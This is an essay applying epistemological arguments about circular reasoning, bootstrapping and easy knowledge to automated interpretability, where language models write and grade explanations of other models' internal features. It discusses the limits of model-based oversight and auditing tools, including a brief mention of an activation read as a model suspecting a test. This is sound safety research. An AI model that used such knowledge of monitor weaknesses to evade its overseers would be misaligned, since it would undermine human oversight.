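# Epistemic circularity and bootstrapping when AI models validate explanations of other models' internals

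## What does it mean for one model to validate another model's internals?

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to explain, in ordinary words, what happens inside neural networks, most often other language models. One model writes the explanations, and often a second model, or the same one, grades them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) calls this a self-referential loop, because language models both generate and evaluate the explanations, with very little human oversight of either step. Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief have long worried about similar loops. An argument for a source's reliability is epistemically circular when we accept its premises only because we trust that source. Bootstrapping is a stark case, in which someone concludes that a source is reliable based on a track record where the source itself certified every success.

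The practice took its present form at OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and then score a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. The vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, whose explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and added that these explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour "according to GPT-4". That qualification matters because GPT-4 also wrote the explanations.

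### Activations, features and labels

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Each layer of the network produces a new set for every token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The smallest unit that researchers usually try to interpret is the neuron, one of the intermediate dimensions in a layer's feed-forward block. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as firing on an input when its activation is positive.

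Neurons would be easy to name if each of them tracked one thing. Many appear not to. The same neuron may fire on texts with no evident connection, which researchers call polysemanticity, and a common response since 2023 has been to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, fairly simple network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a much longer list of numbers *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

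*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),  *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the autoencoder learns the *W*s and *b*s. Training brings the rebuilt vector *x̂* closer to *x* while keeping most entries of *f* at zero, with typically under 1% non-zero. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, and its size measures how strongly a text activates that direction. A feature, in the broad sense, is any neuron or direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

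Researchers again disagree about which unit is the right one. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the 2023 project, which he started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main function. The two figures come from different models, tools and measures, so they do not show a single trend. Whichever unit is right, it still needs a description, because neither neurons nor sparse autoencoder features come with one.

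Such a description is called a label, a short statement in natural language of what a feature responds to or does. People can write labels by reading the texts that activate a feature and finding what they share. If the feature fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label is presumably "mathematics"; if it fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label is "spelling mistakes". Both examples come from Kim and colleagues, who also explain that people mostly don't do this work because there are too many features. A typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and studies that rely on manual inspection usually cover around a hundred. At five minutes per feature, one person working full time would need about eleven years to label 262,144 features.

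So a language model does it instead, on limited evidence. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the twenty that activated each neuron most.

This can mislead. Suppose a feature responds to questions addressed to a "you", so it fires equally on "Can you tell me whether this rash is serious?" and "Can you recommend a plumber?" The text collection includes a large health forum, and eighteen of the twenty strongest examples are medical. The model that writes the label receives texts about rashes, tablets and blood pressure, and it returns "requests for medical advice". This is a sensible summary of the twenty texts, but it misdescribes the feature.

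### Four roles, and who fills them

The subject model is the model whose internals are being explained. The explainer writes explanations of those internals. A scorer uses an explanation to predict or reconstruct activations, which researchers can compare with the real ones. A judge gives a verdict on the explanation, for instance that it is plausible or that it matches a reference answer. Usage in the literature varies, and scorers and judges are easily confused. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had research agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then gave the descriptions to a model that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage versus random text. They call this model a judge, but by the definitions above it is a scorer because it predicts activations.

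In 2026, several kinds of system serve as explainers. Many still work in a single pass, much as they did in 2023. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies such pipelines, with Google's Gemini Flash both writing the labels and scoring them. Other explainers are research agents, which design their own experiments before settling on an explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, with GPT-5 used to match its explanations to those of human experts.

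Other systems take activations as direct input. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez) describes LatentQA, activation oracles and predictive concept decoders, in which a trained language model answers questions about another model's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder, which pairs a model that turns an activation into text with one that turns the text back into an activation. In the newest variety, presented in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026), a trained model writes texts that strongly activate a chosen direction instead of describing it. Anyone can check such a text by running the subject model on it.

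The same model, or copies of it, can occupy more than one role:

| Work | Subject model | Explainer | Scorer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | none |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Apertus-8B | Gemini Flash (GPT-4o mini for comparison) | Gemini Flash | none |
| Haklay and colleagues | GPT-2 and other older models | Claude Opus 4.1 | none | GPT-5 |
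| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | a Claude model | a copy of the subject, trained further | another copy, trained further | none |

There are good reasons for such overlap. It is convenient, and closeness to the subject may help. Barez cites evidence that models trained to explain their own computations do better than outside explainers. But models with a shared origin may also miss the same things. Suppose the explainer in the medical example tends to notice topic before grammar. A judge with the same tendency, looking at the same twenty texts, will find "requests for medical advice" plausible. A scorer with the same tendency will predict strong activation on medical texts and weak activation elsewhere. A single question about plumbers among the test texts would show that this prediction is wrong, but if those texts also came from the health forum, the error would go undetected.

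### What a validation may claim

To "validate" an explanation can mean more than one thing. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for example, the agent's instructions describe a component that "generates validated explanations" through a cycle of hypothesis, test and refinement. "Validated" here could mean that the labels are true, that they predict activations, or that they come from a system whose labels people are generally justified in believing.

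The strongest claim one can make for a single label is that it is true. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives a usable standard for this, which is that a neuron must activate on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its label. "Requests for medical advice" fails this standard because the feature fires on the plumber question, which the label excludes, and stays inactive on "Seeking advice about a persistent cough", which the label covers even though it isn't a question to anyone. The paper also sets out a separate, causal standard, which is whether the concept affects the model's behaviour through the neuron.

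A label can describe what makes a neuron fire without describing what the neuron then does, or the reverse. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

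The claim that a label predicts activations is weaker. How well a label predicts depends on the texts and the scorer. The medical label would do well on the health forum and badly on a home-repair forum, though the label and the feature are the same. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. Feldhus and Kopf note that when the scorer is another opaque model, a high score may reflect a good description or merely that model's own skill at matching patterns. A weak scorer may also predict badly from a true label.

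The claim that the explainer is reliable in general is about the source of the labels, and neither a high score nor a true label is enough to establish it. A bad explainer is sometimes right. The explainer in the example may handle spelling mistakes and mathematics well. Most practical use depends on this claim about general reliability. If researchers inspect a hundred features out of 262,144, they accept more than 99.9% of the labels because they trust the explainer that produced them.

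People already act on labels of this kind. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons for safety work partly by their automated descriptions, and in some cases a Claude agent made the choice. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The company warns that the explanations can be wrong, and its researchers try to corroborate them by independent methods before fully trusting them. Without that check, an engineer who wants a model to stop giving medical advice may switch off the feature labeled "medical" and instead damage the model's handling of questions in general.

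### Reliability, justification and the central question

A source is reliable when most of what it delivers is true, in the conditions where people use it. It can be reliable without anyone knowing that it is. An explainer might be reliable about features that track topics and unreliable about features that track grammar. Kim and colleagues describe a roughly similar failure, "missed syntax", in which explanations omit a surface pattern that the activating texts share.

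Reliability in this sense also requires more than consistency, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading every day. Van der Ben and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the consistency of interpretability scores, and they say explicitly that they do not test whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. For one common scoring method, a standard measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect came out slightly below zero when only the random draw of example texts changed. Such inconsistency counts against a score, but even perfect consistency would not show that the labels were true.

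Justification belongs to the person who holds the belief. She is justified when she has good enough grounds for it, even if the belief is false. Someone who reads the twenty example texts, eighteen of them medical, has some justification for accepting the medical label, although that label is wrong. Picking a label by tossing a coin would give her no justification, even if the label happened to be correct.

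Philosophers disagree about how the two notions connect. Some hold that coming from a reliable source is enough to justify a belief, even if the believer has never investigated the source. Others hold that she first needs some reason to think the source is reliable. On the first view, a researcher who has never tested her explainer may still be justified in believing its labels, if it is in fact reliable. On the second, she is not yet justified in believing any of them.

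The central question is whether justified confidence in one model's explanations of another can rise without any independent check on the explainer. An independent check is a test whose outcome depends on whether the explanation is true and not on the explainer's judgement or errors.

Checking a particular label is often much easier. Someone who doubts the medical label can run the subject model on "Can you recommend a plumber?", see that the feature fires, and correct the mistake. Not every explanation can be tested this easily. Anthropic's researchers point out that they do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot directly check whether a text describing it is accurate. Even when a test is easy to run, someone has to think of a prompt that exposes the error, and correcting one label leaves the others unchanged.

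If an explainer tends to report topics for features that track grammar, it will repeat that mistake thousands of times, and a judge with the same tendency will approve the results. The judge would approve the labels for these features even if every one were false, so a researcher who counts each approval as a separate piece of evidence may overestimate the explainer's reliability.

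## What kinds of circularity are there, and which ones arise here?

A researcher who counts a judge's approvals and concludes that her explainer is reliable is giving a track-record argument, which means inferring that a source is reliable because a sample of its outputs turned out true. People assess weather forecasters this way, and the method is fine as long as they can check the weather for themselves. It becomes suspicious when the only way to check the outputs is to ask the same source again. Asking a man whether he is honest has this problem, because a liar would also say yes. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man that question, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts.

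### Alston's track-record argument

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, took up a particularly hard case, the reliability of sense perception. He does not think the reliability of perception is self-evident, so anyone who is justified in believing in it must have reasons. The simplest reason is a record of success. With his own examples filled in, the argument runs:

1. At one time, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree in front of him, and there was a tree in front of him.
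2. At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was a goldfinch outside the window.
3. And so on, for a large and carefully chosen sample, in which 97% of the beliefs were true.
4. Therefore, sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

Alston calls an argument logically circular when its conclusion is also one of its premises. For example, "It is raining, therefore it is raining" is valid, but nobody could use it to find out whether it is raining. The argument about sense experience is not logically circular. Its premises are reports of particular beliefs and of particular facts about trees and birds, and none of them is the claim that sense experience is reliable.

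Still, the second half of each premise relies on perception. To learn that there really was a goldfinch, someone must look. A camera could record the scene, but then someone must look at the photograph. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could calculate that a goldfinch was outside the window, much as astronomers located Neptune before anyone had seen it, but that science would still rest on observations. Arguments from successful prediction have the same problem, because someone has to look to see whether a prediction came true.

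Someone who accepts the premises is therefore already trusting her senses, even if she has never asked whether they are reliable. Alston says that she assumes their reliability "practically", meaning that she forms her beliefs as if they were reliable. If somebody keeps asking why she accepts the premises, she will eventually have to appeal to the reliability of her senses. Anyone who seriously doubted the senses would also doubt the premises, so the argument could not rationally persuade him.

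Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It arises because humans depend on their senses to learn about trees, not because of the argument's form or the meaning of its words. Creatures that could learn about trees without using senses could accept the same premises without circularity.

### Why circularity need not prevent justification

An argument that takes its conclusion for granted looks worthless. Alston reached the surprising result that it need not be. He lists what it takes for a person to justify a belief by an argument:

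- (A) She is justified in believing the premises.
- (B) The premises, if true, are a good reason to think that the conclusion is at least likely to be true.
- (C) She knows, or is justified in believing, that the premises support the conclusion in this way.
- (D) Inferring the conclusion from the premises is enough to make her justified in believing it, even if she was not justified before.

Alston thinks (C) is too demanding but grants it for the sake of argument. Epistemic circularity seems to threaten (D). If she had to be justified in believing that perception is reliable before she could be justified in believing that there was a tree, she would already need the justification that the argument was meant to supply. If every other argument for the reliability of perception has the same defect, she could never be justified in either belief.

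Whether the threat is real depends on what it takes to be justified in a perceptual belief. Alston considers the principle that someone is justified in believing there is a tree if it looks to her as though there is one, she believes it on that basis, and she has no overriding reason to think otherwise. She does not need to have investigated her eyesight first. If this principle is correct, she can be justified in believing every premise while merely relying on perception in practice. She can then infer that perception is reliable, which gives her belief in its reliability a justification it lacked before.

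Alston defends this with a regress argument. Suppose the look of the tree justifies her belief only if she is also justified in believing that such looks are a reliable guide. By the same reasoning, the look and this extra belief would be enough only if she were also justified in believing that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to suffice without proof of its reliability, and Alston sees no reason why the look of the tree can't be that condition.

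Alston claims only that circularity does not prevent a proof of his principle, not that he has given one. He also accepts that a circular argument cannot persuade someone who does not trust the source even in practice. At most, it can lead someone who already relies on her senses to believe explicitly that they are reliable. A later critique, *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?*, concedes that one can be justified in believing the premises without first being justified in believing the conclusion, but maintains that this removes only one reason for distrusting circular arguments.

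Under a similar principle for explainers, a researcher would be justified in accepting the label an explainer gives a feature if she has no overriding reason to doubt it. Someone who thinks a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source might agree, provided the explainer is in fact reliable. But researchers often do have reasons for doubt, such as the missed syntax that Kim and colleagues found and Anthropic's warning about its own autoencoders. Alston's principle may not apply to anyone who knows of these.

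### Being justified and showing it

Alston's result depends on a distinction between being justified, which is a state a person can be in, and justifying, which is something she does by producing an argument. The way a colleague looks and talks might justify her in thinking that he is angry, even if she could not say which signs she relied on. Likewise, she can be justified in believing that there is a tree without ever having argued for it.

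Suppose, though, that she wants to show that she is justified and to leave nothing unexamined. Her reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. Am I justified in believing that perception is reliable? Yes, because I have a track record of true perceptual beliefs.
2. Am I justified in accepting that record, for example that there was a tree? Yes, because it looked to me as if there was, and beliefs formed in that way are justified.
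3. Am I justified in accepting that principle about beliefs? Only if I am justified in believing that beliefs formed in that way are mostly true.

But that is the claim she set out to justify, and she now needs it as a premise, so the argument has become logically circular. This last step assumes that a way of forming beliefs can justify them only if it is reliable. Alston holds this view but admits it is controversial. He adds that if it is wrong, epistemic circularity does even less harm.

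Alston says a person has "fully reflective justification" for a belief when she has argued successfully for every premise she uses at any stage. He concludes that nobody can have it for any belief. A person can support one source of belief with a second and the second with a third, but people have a limited number of sources, so she will eventually have to use one of them again.

This does not lead to scepticism, because a person can be justified in a belief without being able to justify every assumption behind it. It does limit what critics of automated interpretability can reasonably demand. A researcher who compares labels with measured activations still trusts the software that recorded the activations and her own reading of the numbers. Critics therefore have to argue that she assumed the explainer was reliable when its reliability was in question, not just that she assumed something.

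### The crystal ball

If circular arguments can justify their conclusions, they may seem to justify too much. Alston raised this worry in his 1993 book *The Reliability of Sense Perception*. He observed that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a track-record argument can show that it is, just as with perception. The gazer can check each vision by consulting the ball again. Alston objected that such an argument does not help people who want to separate the sources they can trust from those they cannot.

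The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the passage as puzzling, since Alston had just argued that a circular argument can show a source to be reliable. It suggests that "show" can mean either giving a good argument from justified premises or convincing a particular audience from premises that the audience accepts. A circular argument might justify a belief and still be useless for convincing anyone who has doubts.

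Alston later wrote that he had overreacted, as *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?* recounts, and suggested that perception supports itself in a richer way than crystal balls might. We use our senses to learn how eyes and ears work, and so when to trust them. But according to *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016), in 2006 he again held that epistemically circular arguments do not separate reliable sources from unreliable ones.

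Lynch and Silva illustrate the difficulty with two people who disagree about everything they see. Susan trusts her senses. Sally, whenever she seems to see a lake, concludes that there is no lake and that she is living in the Matrix. Each could produce a track-record argument for her own method. If Alston is right, Susan's argument may justify her belief that her senses are reliable, but she still has no answer to Sally. Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan for becoming less confident once she notices this.

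Two explainers could be in the same position as Susan and Sally. One labels a feature "requests for medical advice" and the other labels it "questions addressed to 'you'". If each certifies its own labels, both will have excellent records, and those records won't help a researcher choose between them.

### Where "premise-circular" and "rule-circular" come from

Philosophers often use another pair of terms for these problems, "premise-circular" and "rule-circular", which are easy to misattribute to Alston. He distinguishes logical from epistemic circularity. Premise-circularity is what he calls logical circularity, but rule-circularity is a separate idea that comes from an older debate about how to justify induction and logic.

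The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite drew the underlying distinction in 1946 lectures that became part of his book *Scientific Explanation*. He wanted to defend induction by pointing to its past success, which is itself an inductive argument. He replied to the charge of circularity that the argument does not include the reliability of induction among its premises, but only uses induction to get from the premises to the conclusion. He granted that this was circular in a way, but called it "a peculiar sort of circularity whose viciousness is by no means obvious" (quoted in *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?*). *Braithwaite's Inductive Justification of Induction* (1961) treated his attempt as the most carefully constructed of its kind, but set out to expose its deficiencies.

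James Van Cleve, also writing about induction, used the phrase "epistemic circularity" in 1984, two years before Alston's paper, but in a stricter sense. For Van Cleve, an argument is epistemically circular only if a person must already know its conclusion, or be justified in believing it, to learn it from the argument. Such an argument is useless by definition, and Van Cleve denied that inductive arguments for induction are of this kind. Alston's version requires only that the person rely on the source in practice, so it leaves open whether the circularity is harmful.

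Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, contrasted "grossly circular" arguments, which have their conclusion among their premises, with "rule-circular" ones. Two years later Goldman (2003), in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, reported that epistemologists had come to call the familiar kind "premise circularity". Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, uses both of the current labels and gives a simple example of a rule-circular argument. It concerns modus ponens, the rule that allows us to infer *Q* from *P* and "if *P*, then *Q*":

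1. Mom says that reasoning by modus ponens is valid.
2. If Mom says that reasoning by modus ponens is valid, then it is valid.
3. Therefore, reasoning by modus ponens is valid.

The conclusion is not among the premises, but the step that leads to it is an instance of modus ponens.

An argument is rule-circular if we use the rule it supports to get from the premises to the conclusion, and epistemically circular if we use the source it supports to find out that the premises are true. The argument about modus ponens is not epistemically circular if we learned what Mom thinks by asking her. Alston's argument about perception is not rule-circular, because its last step is a generalisation from a sample, which is not a form of perception. An argument can also be circular in both ways, as when someone argues by induction that induction works and has also used induction to establish its past successes.

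Several philosophers have defended rule-circular arguments, among them Michael Dummett and Crispin Wright. Boghossian defends them too, but he warns that without some restriction they keep "bad company". A reasoner who already follows an absurd rule can use it to justify that same rule. For example, suppose a rule lets us infer from any statement that all snow is white. If we assume that today is Tuesday, the rule lets us infer that all snow is white. So if today is Tuesday, all snow is white. The same argument works for any other statement, so we can conclude that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood.

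Boghossian looks for a restriction in how logical words get their meaning. Reasoning by modus ponens is plausibly part of meaning "if" by "if", so a person may be entitled to use the rule before justifying it.

Dogramaci shows that a rule-circular argument can make a rule that usually works seem infallible. If 99.999% of *F*s are *G*s, and some individual is an *F*, it is usually reasonable to conclude that the individual is a *G*. One can apply this rule to an arbitrary case and then generalise to conclude that the rule never fails. But it does fail for Ringo Starr, since he is a person and 99.999% of people are not Ringo Starr, so the rule would lead us to conclude that he is not Ringo Starr. Dogramaci blames the generalisation from an arbitrary case, not the use of the rule as such.

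### Four ways to argue that an explainer is reliable

Researchers who want to show that an explainer is reliable might argue in any of these ways, or in none of them. The crudest approach is to assume it:

1. The explainer's labels for this subject model are mostly true.
2. The explainer produced the 1,000 labels in this sample.
3. So the 1,000 labels in this sample are mostly true.
4. Therefore, the explainer is reliable for this subject model.

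This argument is premise-circular, because a reliable explainer is simply one whose labels are mostly true. Nobody would publish it in this form, but different wording can hide the circularity. A paper might treat a public database of labels as correct and use it to confirm the explainer's output, without mentioning that the same explainer generated the whole database. It is not always clear how much an argument must be reworded before it stops being premise-circular. Fulmer (2024) observes in *Is Validity Circular?* that premise circularity, unlike validity, is not well defined.

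A researcher might instead apply the explainer's method to the explainer's own record. If the explainer labels each feature from its twenty strongest examples, she could argue:

1. The explainer reaches its labels by generalising from the strongest examples.
2. People tested its twenty highest-scoring labels by hand, and all twenty were true.
3. Therefore, generalising from the strongest examples yields true labels.

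This is rule-circular but not epistemically circular. She generalised from the strongest examples, as the explainer did, but people tested the twenty labels themselves instead of trusting the explainer. The weakness is that she inferred from the best twenty labels to all the others, which is the same kind of inference that led the explainer to "requests for medical advice". A careless method would also look good if researchers judged it by its best results. Boghossian's defence of modus ponens does not help here, because no word gets its meaning from the practice of summarising twenty texts.

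The argument that most resembles Alston's uses the explainer to certify its own track record:

1. The explainer labeled one feature "requests for medical advice", and that feature does respond to requests for medical advice.
2. The explainer labeled another feature "spelling mistakes", and that feature does respond to spelling mistakes.
3. And so on, for 1,000 features.
4. Therefore, the explainer is reliable.

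Suppose the researcher established the second half of each premise by showing the explainer the same texts again and asking whether its label was right. Her argument would then be epistemically circular by Lynch and Silva's definition, because it concludes that a source is reliable and she believes at least one premise as a result of using that source, without which she would not have been justified in believing it. It would also be bootstrapping, with the same form as Jonathan Vogel's story of a driver who checks her fuel gauge against itself, which Stewart Cohen and others discuss as a problem of "easy knowledge".

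She could ask a different model. Alston says of the goldfinch that getting someone else to look "hardly changes the logic of the situation", because the other person also relies on sense perception. Whether a second model changes anything depends on what we count as the source. If the source is this particular explainer, a judge from another company is a different source, and the argument is no longer epistemically circular. But the argument is still circular if the source is language models summarising strongly activating texts, because that includes the judge. Alston does not settle how broadly to define a source. Even on the narrow definition, avoiding circularity would help little if both models overlooked grammar in the same way.

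The remaining argument compares predictions with measurements:

1. Given only a feature's label, a scorer predicted how strongly the feature would activate on each of 200 new texts.
2. Researchers ran the subject model on those texts and measured the activations.
3. For most features in a random sample, the predictions came close to the measurements.
4. If most of the labels were false, the predictions would probably have been much worse.
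5. Therefore, the explainer's labels are mostly true.

This argument is not circular in any of the senses discussed so far, because researchers can accept every premise without trusting the explainer. Even if the same model is both explainer and scorer, as in OpenAI's 2023 work, they can check its predictions against what the subject model did.

The argument can still be bad if the texts are too much alike, as they were on the health forum. It can also become circular again if the researchers let the explainer choose the texts and their only reason to think the texts varied enough is that the explainer said so.

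### Is an explainer a basic source?

Alston's tolerance for epistemic circularity is easiest to accept for perception, where there seems to be no alternative. He calls a source "basic" if any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability will use premises drawn from that source. He thinks sense perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all plausibly basic.

An explainer need not be a basic source. By this definition, one cogent argument with premises from elsewhere is enough to show that a source is not basic. A good comparison of predictions with measured activations provides such an argument, and so does a direct test with a new prompt, like the question about plumbers. In the case of the goldfinch, every camera or instrument eventually required somebody to look, but a researcher can read off an activation without using the explainer. She is in the same position as Alston's imaginary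 creatures, who could find out about trees without using their senses.

The same argument can be circular for one person and not for another. Sgaravatti, in *Petitio Principii*, defines circularity relative to a person's evidence, and Lynch and Silva likewise describe arguments as circular for a particular thinker. Two researchers might argue from the same thousand premises about labels and features. The argument is epistemically circular for the one whose only evidence is the explainer's approval, but not for the one who has run her own tests.

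These alternatives are feasible even though labelling a large autoencoder by hand would take about eleven years, because a random sample of labels is enough to estimate how reliable the labels are in general. At five minutes per feature, one person could check 200 labels in about 17 hours. If 150 of them were true, she could estimate that roughly 75% of all the labels are true, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, provided that her own checks were accurate.

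A more serious objection is that there may be no other way to check some explanations. A natural language autoencoder might describe an activation as a suspicion that the current conversation is a test, and that description is hard to check without another explanation of the same kind. To the extent that researchers have no other evidence, the explainer is close to a basic source for facts like these. Anthropic's researchers look for independent corroboration, so they evidently do not think they depend on the explainer completely.

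Alston's regress argument does not justify skipping the tests, at least for ordinary labels. It shows that people must trust some sources before proving them reliable, but an explainer does not have to be one of those sources. Researchers can check what the subject model does using their senses and ordinary reasoning, which they already rely on.

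## Can a source earn trust from its own reports?

Drivers can check a car's fuel gauge by other means but usually don't, and the same is true of people who use an explainer. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel used the example of a driver and her gauge to argue against reliabilism, a popular theory of knowledge. The driver's reasoning closely resembles what happens when a model approves its own labels.

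According to the simplest form of reliabilism, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a person knows something if and only if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process produced her belief. The matching theory of justification drops the truth requirement, so a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists usually add that the person must not have a "defeater", which is roughly a reason to give up the belief.

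Richard Fumerton had already objected to this theory in his 1995 book *Metaepistemology and Skepticism*. If justification requires only reliability, a reliable process can justify a belief in its own reliability. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*), and he said the same of memory and induction. He thought this problem was a powerful reason to reject externalism, the family of theories in which justification can depend on facts the believer is unaware of. Fumerton mostly appealed to his readers' sense that such reasoning is absurd, whereas Vogel described a case in detail, so that a reliabilist would have to say which step was wrong.

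### Roxanne and her gauge

Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge. She believes whatever it shows about the tank, but she has no reason to think that it is reliable and no reason to think that it isn't. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out her reasoning roughly like this:

1. On this occasion, the gauge reads "F".
2. On this occasion, the tank is full.
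3. So, on this occasion, the reading matches the contents of the tank.
4. On many other occasions, the reading also matched the contents of the tank.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "F", and her eyesight is good, so a reliabilist accepts line 1. She then believes the tank is full because the gauge shows that it is. She doesn't infer this from a belief that the gauge is reliable, since she has no such belief. But the gauge is in fact reliable, so believing what it shows is a reliable process, and a reliabilist has to accept line 2 as well.

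The remaining steps use ordinary reasoning. Line 3 follows logically from lines 1 and 2. Roxanne repeats the exercise on days when the gauge reads "½" or "¼", and she gets another match each time. Line 5 generalises from this long and varied record, and reliabilists normally consider that kind of induction reliable.

Roxanne began with no justification for believing that her gauge is reliable, and now she apparently has some, although she never checked the fuel level any other way. Vogel thinks it obvious that nobody can find out in this way whether a gauge works, and he concludes that a theory on which every step is legitimate must be false. He wrote about knowledge, but Briesen and others have applied the objection to justification too.

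Vogel's argument requires the gauge to be reliable. If it were broken, a reliabilist could reject line 2 and would have nothing to explain. His objection is that Roxanne has not learned that the gauge is reliable, even though it is.

Titelbaum argues in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the condition about defeaters does not help the reliabilist, because Roxanne merely lacks evidence about the gauge, and treating a lack of evidence as a reason for doubt would go against the spirit of reliabilism. He also shows that the problem can arise without induction. Suppose Roxanne knows in advance that her gauge is either reliable or "anti-reliable", so that its reading never matches the tank. She looks once, sees "F", believes that the tank is full and deduces that the reading matches. One match rules out anti-reliability, so she can deduce that the gauge is reliable.

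### Cohen's generalisation

Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that this problem also arises for theories other than reliabilism. Under a principle he called KR, a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. Anyone who rejects KR allows what Cohen calls basic knowledge, which a person gets from a source before she knows that the source is reliable. Cohen claims that every theory that allows basic knowledge makes it too easy to learn that one's sources are reliable.

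Many philosophers reject KR. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, lists Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick, James Pryor and Ernest Sosa among them, along with Alston, whose defence of circular arguments depends on rejecting a requirement of this kind. Some of these philosophers are not reliabilists. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, points out that some evidentialists, who think justification depends on a person's evidence, also think an experience can justify a belief about the world even if the person has no prior reason to trust experience. They also seem forced to accept each step of a track-record argument for perception.

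In a passage that White quotes in full in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, Cohen illustrates the track-record version with his seven-year-old son, who asks whether his father's colour vision is reliable. Cohen imagines a slide show in which the screen changes colour every few seconds. He sees that the screen is red, notes that he believes it is red, and counts a success. The screen turns blue, he believes it is blue, and he counts another success. Cohen trusts that nobody will think he is gaining evidence about his colour vision. But if he can know the colour of the screen just by looking, he knows every premise of what appears to be a good inductive argument that his colour vision is reliable.

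Cohen's generalisation has gaps. Titelbaum notes that Cohen shows one theory at a time that each allows bootstrapping, which does not prove that he has found exactly the right class of theories. A theory that includes KR might have the same problem. Coherentists, for instance, hold that beliefs become knowledge together, once they fit into a sufficiently coherent system. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and her belief that the gauge is reliable could then become knowledge at the same moment. She would satisfy KR, since she would know that the gauge is reliable when she first gained knowledge from it, but her reasoning would be no better than before.

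To block this, KR must be strengthened to require that a person know a source is reliable independently of anything she learns from that source. This requirement concerns which belief rests on which, not which came first. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, similarly argues that the whole issue depends on this kind of priority, and criticises Cohen for focusing on whether people know that their faculties are reliable.

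### Easy knowledge from a single look

The other version of easy knowledge does not require a track record at all. Cohen's son wants a red table for his room, so they go to a furniture shop and find one that looks red. The boy worries that it might be a white table with red lights shining on it. His father could answer:

1. The table looks red.
2. The table is red.
3. If the table is red, it is not white with red lights shining on it.
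4. So the table is not white with red lights shining on it.

If basic knowledge is possible, Cohen can know that the table is red from the way it looks. He can know line 3 just by thinking about it. The conclusion then follows by closure, roughly the principle that someone who knows one thing and knows that it entails a second can come to know the second by deducing it.

The boy would be right to feel cheated, since his father has not looked at the lamps. White stresses that a white table under red lights would also look red, so the table's appearance alone does not favour either explanation. Cohen adds that the father may have good evidence about how shops light their furniture, and that it would be strange if this were irrelevant to whether he knows the table isn't a white one under red lights. But the father's argument does not depend on that evidence.

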